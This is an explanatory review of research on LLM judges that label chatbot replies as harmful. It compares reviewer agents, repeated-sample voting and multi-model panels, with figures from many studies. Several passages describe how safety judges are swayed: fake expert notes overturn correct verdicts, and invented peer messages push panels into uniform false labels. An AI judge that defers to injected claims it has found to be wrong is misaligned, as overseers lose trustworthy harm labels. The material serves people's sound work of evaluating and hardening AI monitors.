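Anchoring probably matters most on borderline responses, where a second opinion would be most valuable. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Temkit of 12 models, in which the positive or negative tone of earlier conversation turns shifted later judgments, most of all on items the model was uncertain about.

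Showing the reviewer the first agent's reasons could strengthen the effect. In one test in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a small Qwen judge accepted 63.8% of another model's answers as correct when it saw only the answers, and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Only about 36% of the answers were correct, so its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The reasoning in that test supported answers rather than harm labels, but a fluent argument for a wrong verdict could persuade a reviewer just as easily.

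Even a judge that can look up the facts for itself can be swayed by a report of someone else's verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges tools to check whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records to a new database. They then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the one the judge gave without the note. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In most of the reversals by two Claude judges (67% and 75%), the judge investigated, wrote down the correct conclusion and then gave the verdict in the note.

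Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted most when the note cited a domain expert and least when it cited another language-model judge, though that shift was still substantial. Notes that said "definitely" had more effect than notes that said "might". A developer who uses a reviewer should therefore probably present the first verdict as a tentative one from another model. On four of the five sets of tasks, a note that falsely reported failure overturned more correct verdicts than one that falsely reported success. If the same is true of harm labels, a reviewer would be more likely to accept a mistaken "harmful" verdict than a mistaken "harmless" one.

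### Warning the reviewer

One remedy is to warn the reviewer not to trust the earlier verdict, which Brown and colleagues tried in a single line with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the warning, the note overturned 18% of the judge's correct verdicts but also corrected 30% of its wrong ones, because a note that contradicts a wrong verdict is right. With the warning, the note overturned 5% of the correct verdicts and corrected 12% of the wrong ones.

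For a judge that is right on 80 items out of 100, the note without the warning would spoil about 14 correct verdicts and repair 6 wrong ones, while the note with the warning would spoil 4 and repair 2 or 3. The warning reduces the damage, but the note still spoils more verdicts than it repairs. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also tried a second pass, close to a second-opinion agent, that checked each "fail" verdict and overturned those that cited no specific failure. It made little difference, and the judge still lost 16% of its correct verdicts.

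Kapetanovic and colleagues had mixed results with a warning. On the 219 messages given deliberately wrong labels, GPT-4.1 with the warning was 74.4% accurate whether or not it saw the label. On the 222 messages that the older classifier had got wrong, seeing the label still reduced the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 29.7% to 22.5%. In a test of scores on one text, the warning didn't reduce the drop in scores, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Written reasons may make a judge more accurate, but they don't reliably protect it from anchoring.

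### Hiding the first verdict or changing the model

The most reliable way to prevent anchoring is to hide the first verdict from the second agent. But if the second agent uses the same model and prompt at temperature zero, it will almost always return the same score. A blind second opinion is therefore useful only if something changes, such as the model or the wording of the rubric.

Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Who Should Verify?* that the effect of seeing an earlier answer depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. They then read the justifications of a third model, which had got 786 right, and reviewed its answers.

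| Reviewer | Correct alone | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku was less accurate as a reviewer than it was alone, and less accurate than the draft it was reviewing. GPT-5.4-mini was more accurate as a reviewer than either its own solo answers or the draft. The two models fixed about the same number of errors, so the difference came mostly from how many correct answers they changed to wrong ones. These were knowledge questions, chosen so that models would often disagree, and the models answered in a different role when working alone. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the draft, but it does show that a model's accuracy as a single judge is a poor guide to how well it will review.

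*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared using the same model as a reviewer with using a different one. The reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two Claude reviews, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, also in fresh sessions, found 56.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because it was a different model. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

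Song also had Claude review its work a second time in the same session, with its earlier review still in view. The average F1 score was 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a fresh session. This fits the evidence on anchoring, but the same-model records lack the raw output, and an unchecked program matched the findings to the planted errors. Song's figures for pairs count an error as found if either reviewer reported it. Flagging a response as harmful when either agent flags it is the equivalent rule for harm labels, and it would raise recall but add false alarms.

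None of these studies compares a blind reviewer with a sighted one on harm labels. A developer can do so with fairly little human labelling, because only responses whose labels change affect the comparison. In Bui and Mai's accounting, the number of correct labels after review equals the number before, plus the repairs, minus the spoiled labels. If a reviewer changes 60 labels out of 1,000, people need to read only those 60 responses to find out whether it helped. To find out how often both agents made the same mistake, they would also need to read a sample of the responses on which the agents agreed.

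## Voting over repeated samples from one judge

A second call to the same judge adds little at temperature zero, but at higher temperatures the scores vary from call to call, and a sampled majority vote makes use of that variation. Luo's version has four steps:

1. A program sends the single judge's prompt to the same model K times at temperature 0.7.
2. Each score at or above the threshold is a vote for "harmful", and each lower score is a vote for "safe".
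3. The label with more votes wins, and a tie counts as harmful.
4. The program also averages the K scores. Luo uses this mean to measure rank correlation with the human labels.

Suppose ten calls on the birthday reply return three 0s, six 1s and one 2. The mean score is 0.8 regardless of the threshold, but the vote is seven to three for "harmful" with the threshold at 1 and nine to one for "safe" with the threshold at 2.

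Luo used 10, 20 and 40 calls, all even numbers, so votes can tie. Ties count as harmful, which raises both recall and false alarms. If the judge flags a harmless reply in 40% of its calls, then with 10 calls "harmful" gets a majority 17% of the time and ties another 20%, so the reply is flagged 37% of the time. With 40 calls, ties are rarer and the reply is flagged 13% of the time. Going from 10 calls to 40 therefore reduces the effect of the tie rule as well as adding votes. An odd number of calls avoids ties.

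Luo also uses a setting called top-p, which restricts each call to the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. If a single score has a probability of 95% or more, every call returns that score, so 40 calls give the same label as one.

### Random error and steady bias

Let p be the probability that one call flags a particular reply. If the calls are independent and K is odd, the probability that the majority flags it is

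P = Σ C(K, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (K + 1)/2 to K,

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of K. The table gives the result for four harmful replies.

| Chance that one call flags the reply | Vote of 3 | Vote of 11 | Vote of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

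Voting makes each reply more likely to get the label that the judge gives it most often. If the judge flags a harmful reply in 70% of calls, its misses are random error, and a majority vote over 11 calls removes most of them. If it flags the reply in only 40% of calls, it usually gives the wrong label, and voting makes that label more likely than it would be with a single call.

Voting can therefore lower a judge's recall. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful replies, and the judge flags each of 40 replies in 90% of calls and each of the other 60 in 40%. A single call catches 60 harmful replies on average, while a majority vote over 11 calls catches about 55.

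Voting can help most with precision when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and the judge flags each harmful reply in 90% of calls and each harmless one in 10%. Precision is 8% with a single call, 26% with a vote of three, and 97% with a vote of 11. But these figures assume that the false alarms fall on different replies each time. If the judge flags the same tenth of the harmless replies on every call, precision stays below 10% however many votes there are.

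Judges seem to be closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors on repeated calls were correlated on LLMBar, a test where the judge picks the better of two answers. With a correlation of 0, an error on one call would not help predict an error on the next call for the same item. With a correlation of 1, all calls on an item would be right or wrong together. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The binomial formula still holds for each item, but p is close to 0 or 1 for most items, which makes the correlation high and leaves voting little random error to remove.

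Voting has worked better on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example that amounts to storing 20 answers to one question, 8 right and 12 wrong, then drawing nine and taking the most common. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all different, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same. A harm label has only two values, so all wrong votes on a response are the same.

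### How many calls give a stable verdict

Yagubyan estimated how many calls it takes to get a stable verdict. Each judge had given 50 verdicts on each task at temperature 1. Yagubyan drew K of these at random, 500 times for each K, and counted how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single call matched 86.6% of the time, three calls about 90%, 11 calls 95%, and 20 calls about 97%.

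These averages combine two different groups. Tasks with flip rates below 10% reached 95% with three calls. The 15 tasks with higher flip rates reached only 90% with 15 calls and were still below 95% with 50. According to the abstract, unstable tasks need 15 calls to reach 95%, but the detailed results contradict this. Yagubyan suggests making 5 to 10 calls on every case first, then 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones. Clear-cut harm labels would probably need fewer calls than these deliberately close comparisons.

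The curve measures how consistently the judge reaches its 50-call verdict, not whether that verdict is correct. Yagubyan calls mismatches with the 50-call verdict incorrect outcomes, but the study has no human labels for these tasks. A judge that gave the same wrong verdict on every call would score 100% after one call.

Stable mistakes are common elsewhere. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), models from two frontier families answered several variants of financial questions. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the variants, and 77.7% of those were identical every time, so nearly half of the wrong answers would have won a unanimous vote. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models rank their own answers using increasing amounts of computation. The random error fell steadily, but a bias remained.

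Voting can reduce a bias if something that triggers it changes between calls. In Yagubyan's comparisons, the answers appeared in random order, so a preference for the first one tended to cancel out over many votes. A developer could vary the wording of the judge's prompt for the same reason. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) had one Llama 3.1 8B judge label about 2.46 million chatbot outputs under three different prompts, using categories such as compliance, refusal and safe redirection. All three labels matched on 75.1% of the outputs. Agreement was only 48% for safe redirection, perhaps because the judge saw the output without the user's request. The study did not use human labels to check whether the majority label was more accurate than the label from any one prompt.

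### Does voting make labels more accurate?

The clearest gains come from a task outside safety, deciding whether summaries are factually consistent with their source articles. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three judges each labelled every summary three times. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, measured against human labels.

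| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting scored 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points higher than the average run, and for the last two judges it also beat the best single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy. This conclusion is less certain, because the scores without sampling were all within about one standard deviation of the average run.

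Safety labels may contain little random error for voting to remove. *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks for models that take spoken input, had a GPT-4o judge label 1,080 pairs of prompts and replies three times at temperature 0.5. The three labels differed on only 0.83% of the pairs, or about nine, so a majority vote could differ from a single call only on those nine. Luo did compare votes with human labels and describes the gains on psychosocial harms as marginal, and with a DeepSeek judge, voting lowered recall on privacy violations from 70% to 65%.

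*SafeLawBench* (2025) tests models on exam questions about safety law. Voting raised the average score of 18 out of 20 models. Vicuna-7B, whose answers varied most between runs, gained the most, while the scores of steadier models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. Vicuna-13B lost 0.6%, which *SafeLawBench* attributes to its low accuracy and variable answers. These results fit the binomial formula, which predicts that a model gains from voting if its answers vary and the right answer is usually the most common one.

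*HIDBench* (2026), which tests models on finding intrusions in computer security logs, reports a much bigger effect. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 were close to random with one call and competitive with three calls, but five or seven calls added almost nothing more. Claude Opus 4.6 was already stable with one call. If intrusions were rare in the logs, a drop in random false alarms could explain much of the other two models' improvement.

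Other recent judges also vary less. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had judges find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. One GPT-6 judge gave the same answer in all three passes on 15 of 20 cases and another did so on 19, while GPT-5.5 and the older OpenAI o3 each did so on at most 8. A yes/no harm label leaves far less room for variation than choosing a step, so developers using current models may find that most of their votes are unanimous.

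*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows that a small average gain from voting can hide losses on many questions. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, voting reduces the chance of a right answer from 20% to nearly zero. The average still rose because a minority of questions had large gains, up to 70 percentage points.

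These questions were hard for weak models, but a good judge should be right more often than not on most replies. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could still miss the same trade-off on borderline replies.

### Majority label, mean score or label probabilities

A majority label discards the size of each score. Suppose one reply gets six 0s and four 2s, while another gets three 0s and seven 1s. If scores of 1 or more count as harmful, the vote labels the first reply safe and the second harmful, but the first has the higher mean, 0.8 against 0.7. The mean gives more weight to scores for severe harm, so it may be the better guide to which replies people should read first. A developer who wants to turn the mean into a label has to choose a new threshold, because a threshold of 1 would label both replies safe.

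If the judge prints only a score, one call can often replace the vote. The model computes a probability for each possible score before it prints one, and some providers return these probabilities. Suppose a score of 1 or more counts as harmful, and the probabilities are 40% for 0, 35% for 1 and 25% for 2. At temperature zero the judge prints 0, so the reply is labeled safe. But at temperature 1 each sample has a 60% chance of scoring 1 or more, so a majority vote over many samples would almost certainly label the reply harmful. Adding the probabilities for 1 and 2 gives the same label as that vote, and weighting each score by its probability gives the mean score, 0.85.

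Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this weighted mean with the most likely score. They measured how often a judge preferred the same response as the human annotators, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The gains were small on safety items. When judges scored each response separately without writing an explanation, the mean raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.7% for GPT-4o and from 78.2% to 80.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When Llama wrote a short explanation first, the mean lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 73.0%.

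Much of the mean's overall advantage over the likeliest score came from breaking ties, because two responses often had the same likeliest score but different means. When the likeliest scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. This is a good reason to use the mean for ranking responses, but a weaker reason to use it for yes/no harm labels, where each response is compared with a threshold rather than with another response.

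Written reasons also make the probabilities less informative. Wang and colleagues found that a short explanation cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores by more than half, because the model has committed to one line of reasoning before it gives the score. In an extreme case, Bahuguna found that even when one of Qwen's 64 answers disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave the letter it printed a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than that of the next most likely letter. For a judge that reasons first, the probabilities from one call therefore don't show how often another call would reach a different verdict, so measuring that requires repeated calls.

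### Stopping once the vote is settled

A vote can stop as soon as the remaining calls cannot change the winner. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an exact rule for this. An 11-call vote on a harm label stops when either label has six votes. This takes six calls if the judge always gives the same label, and about 9.3 on average if it is equally likely to give either label. The result always matches the majority label from all 11 calls. The calls have to run one after another or in small batches, so the vote uses less computation but takes longer than running all 11 at once.

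Looser rules save more calls but can change the label. *BARS* (2026) compares several. One stops when a fixed number of votes in a row agree. With a run of three, a harmful reply that the judge flags in 70% of calls has about a 3% chance of being labelled safe after the first three calls. Another rule continues sampling until the leading label is ahead by a margin that grows with the square root of the number of calls. A third uses a statistical test designed for checking after every call, since an ordinary test would sometimes stop on a lead that arose by chance. *BARS* adds the option of returning no answer when the vote stays unsettled. A developer could send the replies left without a label to a person.

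Agreement among the first few calls is a poor sign that the label is right. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer after eight calls if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise using all 64. Compared with always using 64 calls, this took 63% as many calls for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama, and accuracy stayed within 0.15 percentage points. Even on the questions where the votes agreed most, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

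Developers can also spread a fixed number of calls unevenly across replies. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more calls to the items whose scores vary most, to keep each item's mean score close to the value that unlimited calls would give. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies a similar idea to repeated test runs of a model at the UK AI Security Institute. With 200 items and ten planned runs of each, stopping where the estimates were already precise removed 57% to 97% of the runs across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. These were runs of the model under test, not votes by a judge, but judge votes should offer similar savings if most replies get the same label every time.

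## Voting among different models

A judge called several times on the same response tends to repeat its mistakes. A panel of different models might avoid this, because models from different developers are trained on partly different data and may err on different responses. If one judge labels a harmful reply safe because the reply opens with an apology, two judges without that bias can outvote it.

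The mathematical case for voting goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter picks the correct one with probability p. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is correct then rises toward 1 as the group grows if p is above one half, and falls if p is below one half. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right 89.6% of the time by majority vote, and nine would be right 98% of the time.

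These gains depend on the judges making independent errors. If three judges are wrong about the same 20% of responses, their majority is wrong about that 20% too. Real judges make errors that are correlated but not identical, because some responses are hard for every model and the models learn from much of the same text.

### Beating the average judge and beating the best one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for panels. It compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models. The judges decided whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

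| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three sets, and it cost a seventh to an eighth as much at the prices of the time. Part of the gap in agreement came from GPT-4's prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

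The panel was also fairer to the chatbots under test. On one set of harder questions, each judge that was also tested as a chatbot gave itself a more inflated score than any other judge gave it. Averaging scores from different developers' models reduces this bias, which is a good reason for a benchmark to use a panel even if its labels are no more accurate overall.

The panel's kappa was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the average of its three small models. Compared with the best of the three, it was 0.014 higher on Natural Questions, 0.004 higher on TriviaQA and 0.006 lower on HotpotQA.

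A panel can be more accurate than its average member without being more accurate than its best one. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is above the judges' average of 76.7% but below the best judge's 90%, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the best one when it is right. If the two weaker judges always gave the same label, they would decide every vote, and the panel would be right only 70% of the time, below the average.

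A developer who knows which judge is best should compare the panel with that judge. But finding the best judge requires human labels. With 200 labelled responses, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the sample can't reliably separate judges that are a few points apart. A developer with few labels might reasonably choose a panel to avoid accidentally relying on a poor judge.

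Studies usually pick the best judge using the same labels they score it with, which gives it a slight advantage. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) acknowledges this about its own comparison, in which the combined verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge. The combined verdict trailed by up to 12.8 points, which is probably more than this advantage can explain.

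### How many independent votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to, after accounting for the mistakes its judges share. Each judge's record has a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. φ (phi) is the correlation between two judges' records, averaged over all pairs of judges.

If k judges made independent mistakes, the variance of their average record would be σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of one judge's record. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (k − 1)φ. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

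n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If φ is 0, all k votes count in full, and if φ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. For nine judges with φ = 0.391,

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

Adding judges with the same average correlation φ can never raise n_eff above 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Five such judges are worth 1.95 independent votes, so the four after the first add less than a quarter of a vote each, on average.

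The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. That also depends on how accurate the members are, so a panel equivalent to two independent votes can be more accurate than one equivalent to four.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by Kohli (2026). The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all running at temperature zero. Each judge took four tests. On MNLI and SNLI, it read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. On AlphaNLI, it chose the more plausible of two explanations. These three tests each had 1,000 items with 100 human labels per item, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. On RewardBench,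 the judge chose the better of two chatbot answers.

Kohli also simulated a majority vote among independent judges, drawing each judge's vote at random according to how often that judge made each kind of mistake on items of similar difficulty.

| Test | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
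| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beat the best judge only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. On the other three tests it lost by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

The simulation probably overstates somewhat how much any real panel could gain from independence. It measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, but an item that people find easy can still be hard for every model. People share some mistakes too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence and explanation tests, about twice as many as the nine models' votes were worth.

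On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. All nine judges were also wrong on another 22 items, but they split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement was visible. A yes/no harm label has only one wrong answer, so nine mistaken judges would always agree.

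The majority was still right more often when all the models agreed (90.9% of items) than when they didn't (63.1%), so a developer could use disagreement to decide which items people should read.

More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and no weighting can recover the right label when every judge is wrong. Dawid–Skene estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without human labels, and gives more weight to those that seem reliable. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires human labels, added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other tests. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with overlapping mistakes, closed 21%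 of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't make them independent either. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

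Much larger panels have the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the three sentence and explanation tests to 32 models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, and by this measure the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes.

### Better judges can share more of their mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a weaker correlation among smaller models. Its ten judges, five open-weight models with two prompts each, chose the better of two responses. Their average error correlation on RewardBench pairs was 0.206, which makes the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset of Ji and colleagues, they were equivalent to 2.89.

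The stronger judges made more similar errors. Hossain and colleagues also formed a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On RewardBench their average accuracy was 92%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent votes. On PKU-SafeRLHF the correlation was 0.60 and they were worth 1.37. Their majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF was right for 68% of the pairs, below their average accuracy of 71%. This can happen when weaker judges share mistakes and outvote a stronger one, as in the example with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%.

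One remedy is to mix strong and weak models, which share fewer mistakes, although the weak ones make more of them. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes on PKU-SafeRLHF from 1.96 to 3.11 and the majority's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. On RewardBench, however, the mixed panel scored 91.5%, while the three frontier judges from different companies scored 93.3% on their own.

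Li and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit in panels of five and seven models. They started with the most accurate models, then replaced one or two with models from roughly the bottom half of the accuracy ranking, chosen because their mistakes overlapped less with those of the rest of the panel. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

Shared mistakes also matter when a benchmark compares two chatbots. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of responses, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 separate observations, so adding judges is no substitute for adding test items. Hossain and colleagues drew many random samples of 100 pairs. In one category, treating every vote as a separate observation gave a statistically significant winner 79% of the time, compared with 52% when they counted each pair only once.

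### Panels that label harmful content

Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues had judges label individual replies as harmful or safe, so their figures are only a rough guide to harm labelling. Li and colleagues came closer by testing another panel of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each labelled as toxic or not by at least 50 people. That panel was worth 1.68 votes, but the comments were written by people rather than a chatbot.

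Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested a panel on safety labels. Six open-weight models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, labelled items from six datasets. The items were chatbot replies, user prompts, turns in a dialogue and descriptions of everyday actions. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

When the models judged alone, the average model flagged 36.4% of the safe items and the panel flagged 21.6%. If the models had kept their individual false-alarm rates but made their mistakes independently, the panel would have flagged 8.6%. Voting therefore reduced false alarms by a little over half as much as it would have with independent mistakes. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.33, so by the formula above, the six models were equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes.

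The voting rule accounts for some of the improvement, because a three–three tie counts as safe. But the panel also seems to have missed less harm, at least in a second round, when Hu and Qu added some uninformative text and asked the models again. In that round the panel flagged 43.0% of the safe items and missed 6.3% of the harmful ones, while the average model flagged 56.5% and missed 8.2%, though this still compares the panel only with the average model.

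Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, asked whether different models vote better than copies of one model. They collected replies from five chatbots to 5,000 prompts and had every possible trio from a pool of six small judge models vote on each reply. For comparison, three copies of Llama 3.1 8B voted on the same replies. The table shows the median result for the 20 mixed trios.

| Chatbot | Recall, mixed trio | Recall, three copies | False alarms, mixed trio | False alarms, three copies |
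|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the mixed trios had better precision and lower false-alarm rates on the two GLM chatbots. But the mixed trios also caught less harm there, and on the two Qwen chatbots they caught more harm and raised more false alarms. Moving the threshold for labelling a response harmful could produce the same pattern. The copies had a higher F1 score on three chatbots, the scores were almost equal on GLM-4-32B, and the mixed trios scored higher only on Qwen3.5-9B. The mixed trios had a higher F1 score than Llama Guard 3 alone on four of the five chatbots.

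Mixing models did correct individual mistakes. In one case, phi-4 wrote a story in which a girl humiliates a boy, and the model that supplied the reference labels marked it harmful. All three copies of Llama labelled it safe. In a mixed trio, Llama made the same mistake, but Qwen3-8B and a Gemma model outvoted it.

The reference labels are a weakness of this study because they came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, rather than from people. A second frontier model agreed with it on 99 of 100 sampled replies, but only nine of those replies were marked harmful by either model, so the check provides little evidence about harmful replies. One of the six judges was also a Qwen model, and any mistakes it shared with the reference model would count as correct.

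The number of votes may be more useful than the majority label. Chen and colleagues found that the share of replies the reference model marked harmful rose with each additional vote, with the largest increase between one vote and two. They suggest logging replies with one vote, sending those with two to a stronger reviewer, and taking the strictest action on those with three. But the mixed trios typically missed half or more of the harmful replies from four of the five chatbots, so a low vote count doesn't mean a reply is safe.

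Averaging several judges' scores isn't a dependable alternative to voting, since the averages did not clearly match human ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

### How benchmarks use panels

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for models that take sound and images as input, uses a majority vote among five models: Qwen-Max, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They vote separately on whether the tested model understood the request, whether its reply was harmful and whether it refused. Three trained annotators also labelled 500 replies, and the panel's harm label matched their majority on 89.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.78. That is good agreement, but we can't tell from it whether the best of the five judges would have matched the annotators just as well alone.

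A panel can also vote on each item in a rubric. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, has up to seven yes/no questions for each prompt about whether the reply contains particular harmful content. The panel answers each question by majority vote. Each "yes" counts for 1, 2 or 3 points depending on severity, and the reply's score is its points divided by the maximum possible.

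Voting on each question can produce a result that no judge gave. Suppose a rubric has three questions, and each of three judges answers "yes" to a different two of them. Every question then gets two "yes" votes out of three, so the reply gets the maximum score, although each judge found only two of the three harms.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses three safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and counts a reply as unsafe when at least two flag it. The classifiers define harm differently. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, while WildGuard also covers privacy and misinformation. If a reply reveals someone's home address, ShieldGemma may not flag it because none of its four policies clearly applies, and the reply then counts as unsafe only if both other classifiers flag it. This kind of disagreement comes from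 the classifiers' definitions of harm, and voting doesn't settle which definition is right.

### When every judge sees the same message

A panel's judges can also become correlated because of something they all read. Hu and Qu's main experiment tested this with the same six models. Each model judged each item alone, then judged it again with a message above the question. In one condition, the message listed six invented peers who had all chosen the wrong label, in lines such as "My current choice is A". In the control condition, the six invented peers all abstained.

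| | Alone | Peers abstain | Peers give the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, average model | 36.4% | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| False alarms, panel | 21.6% | 43.0% | 100% |

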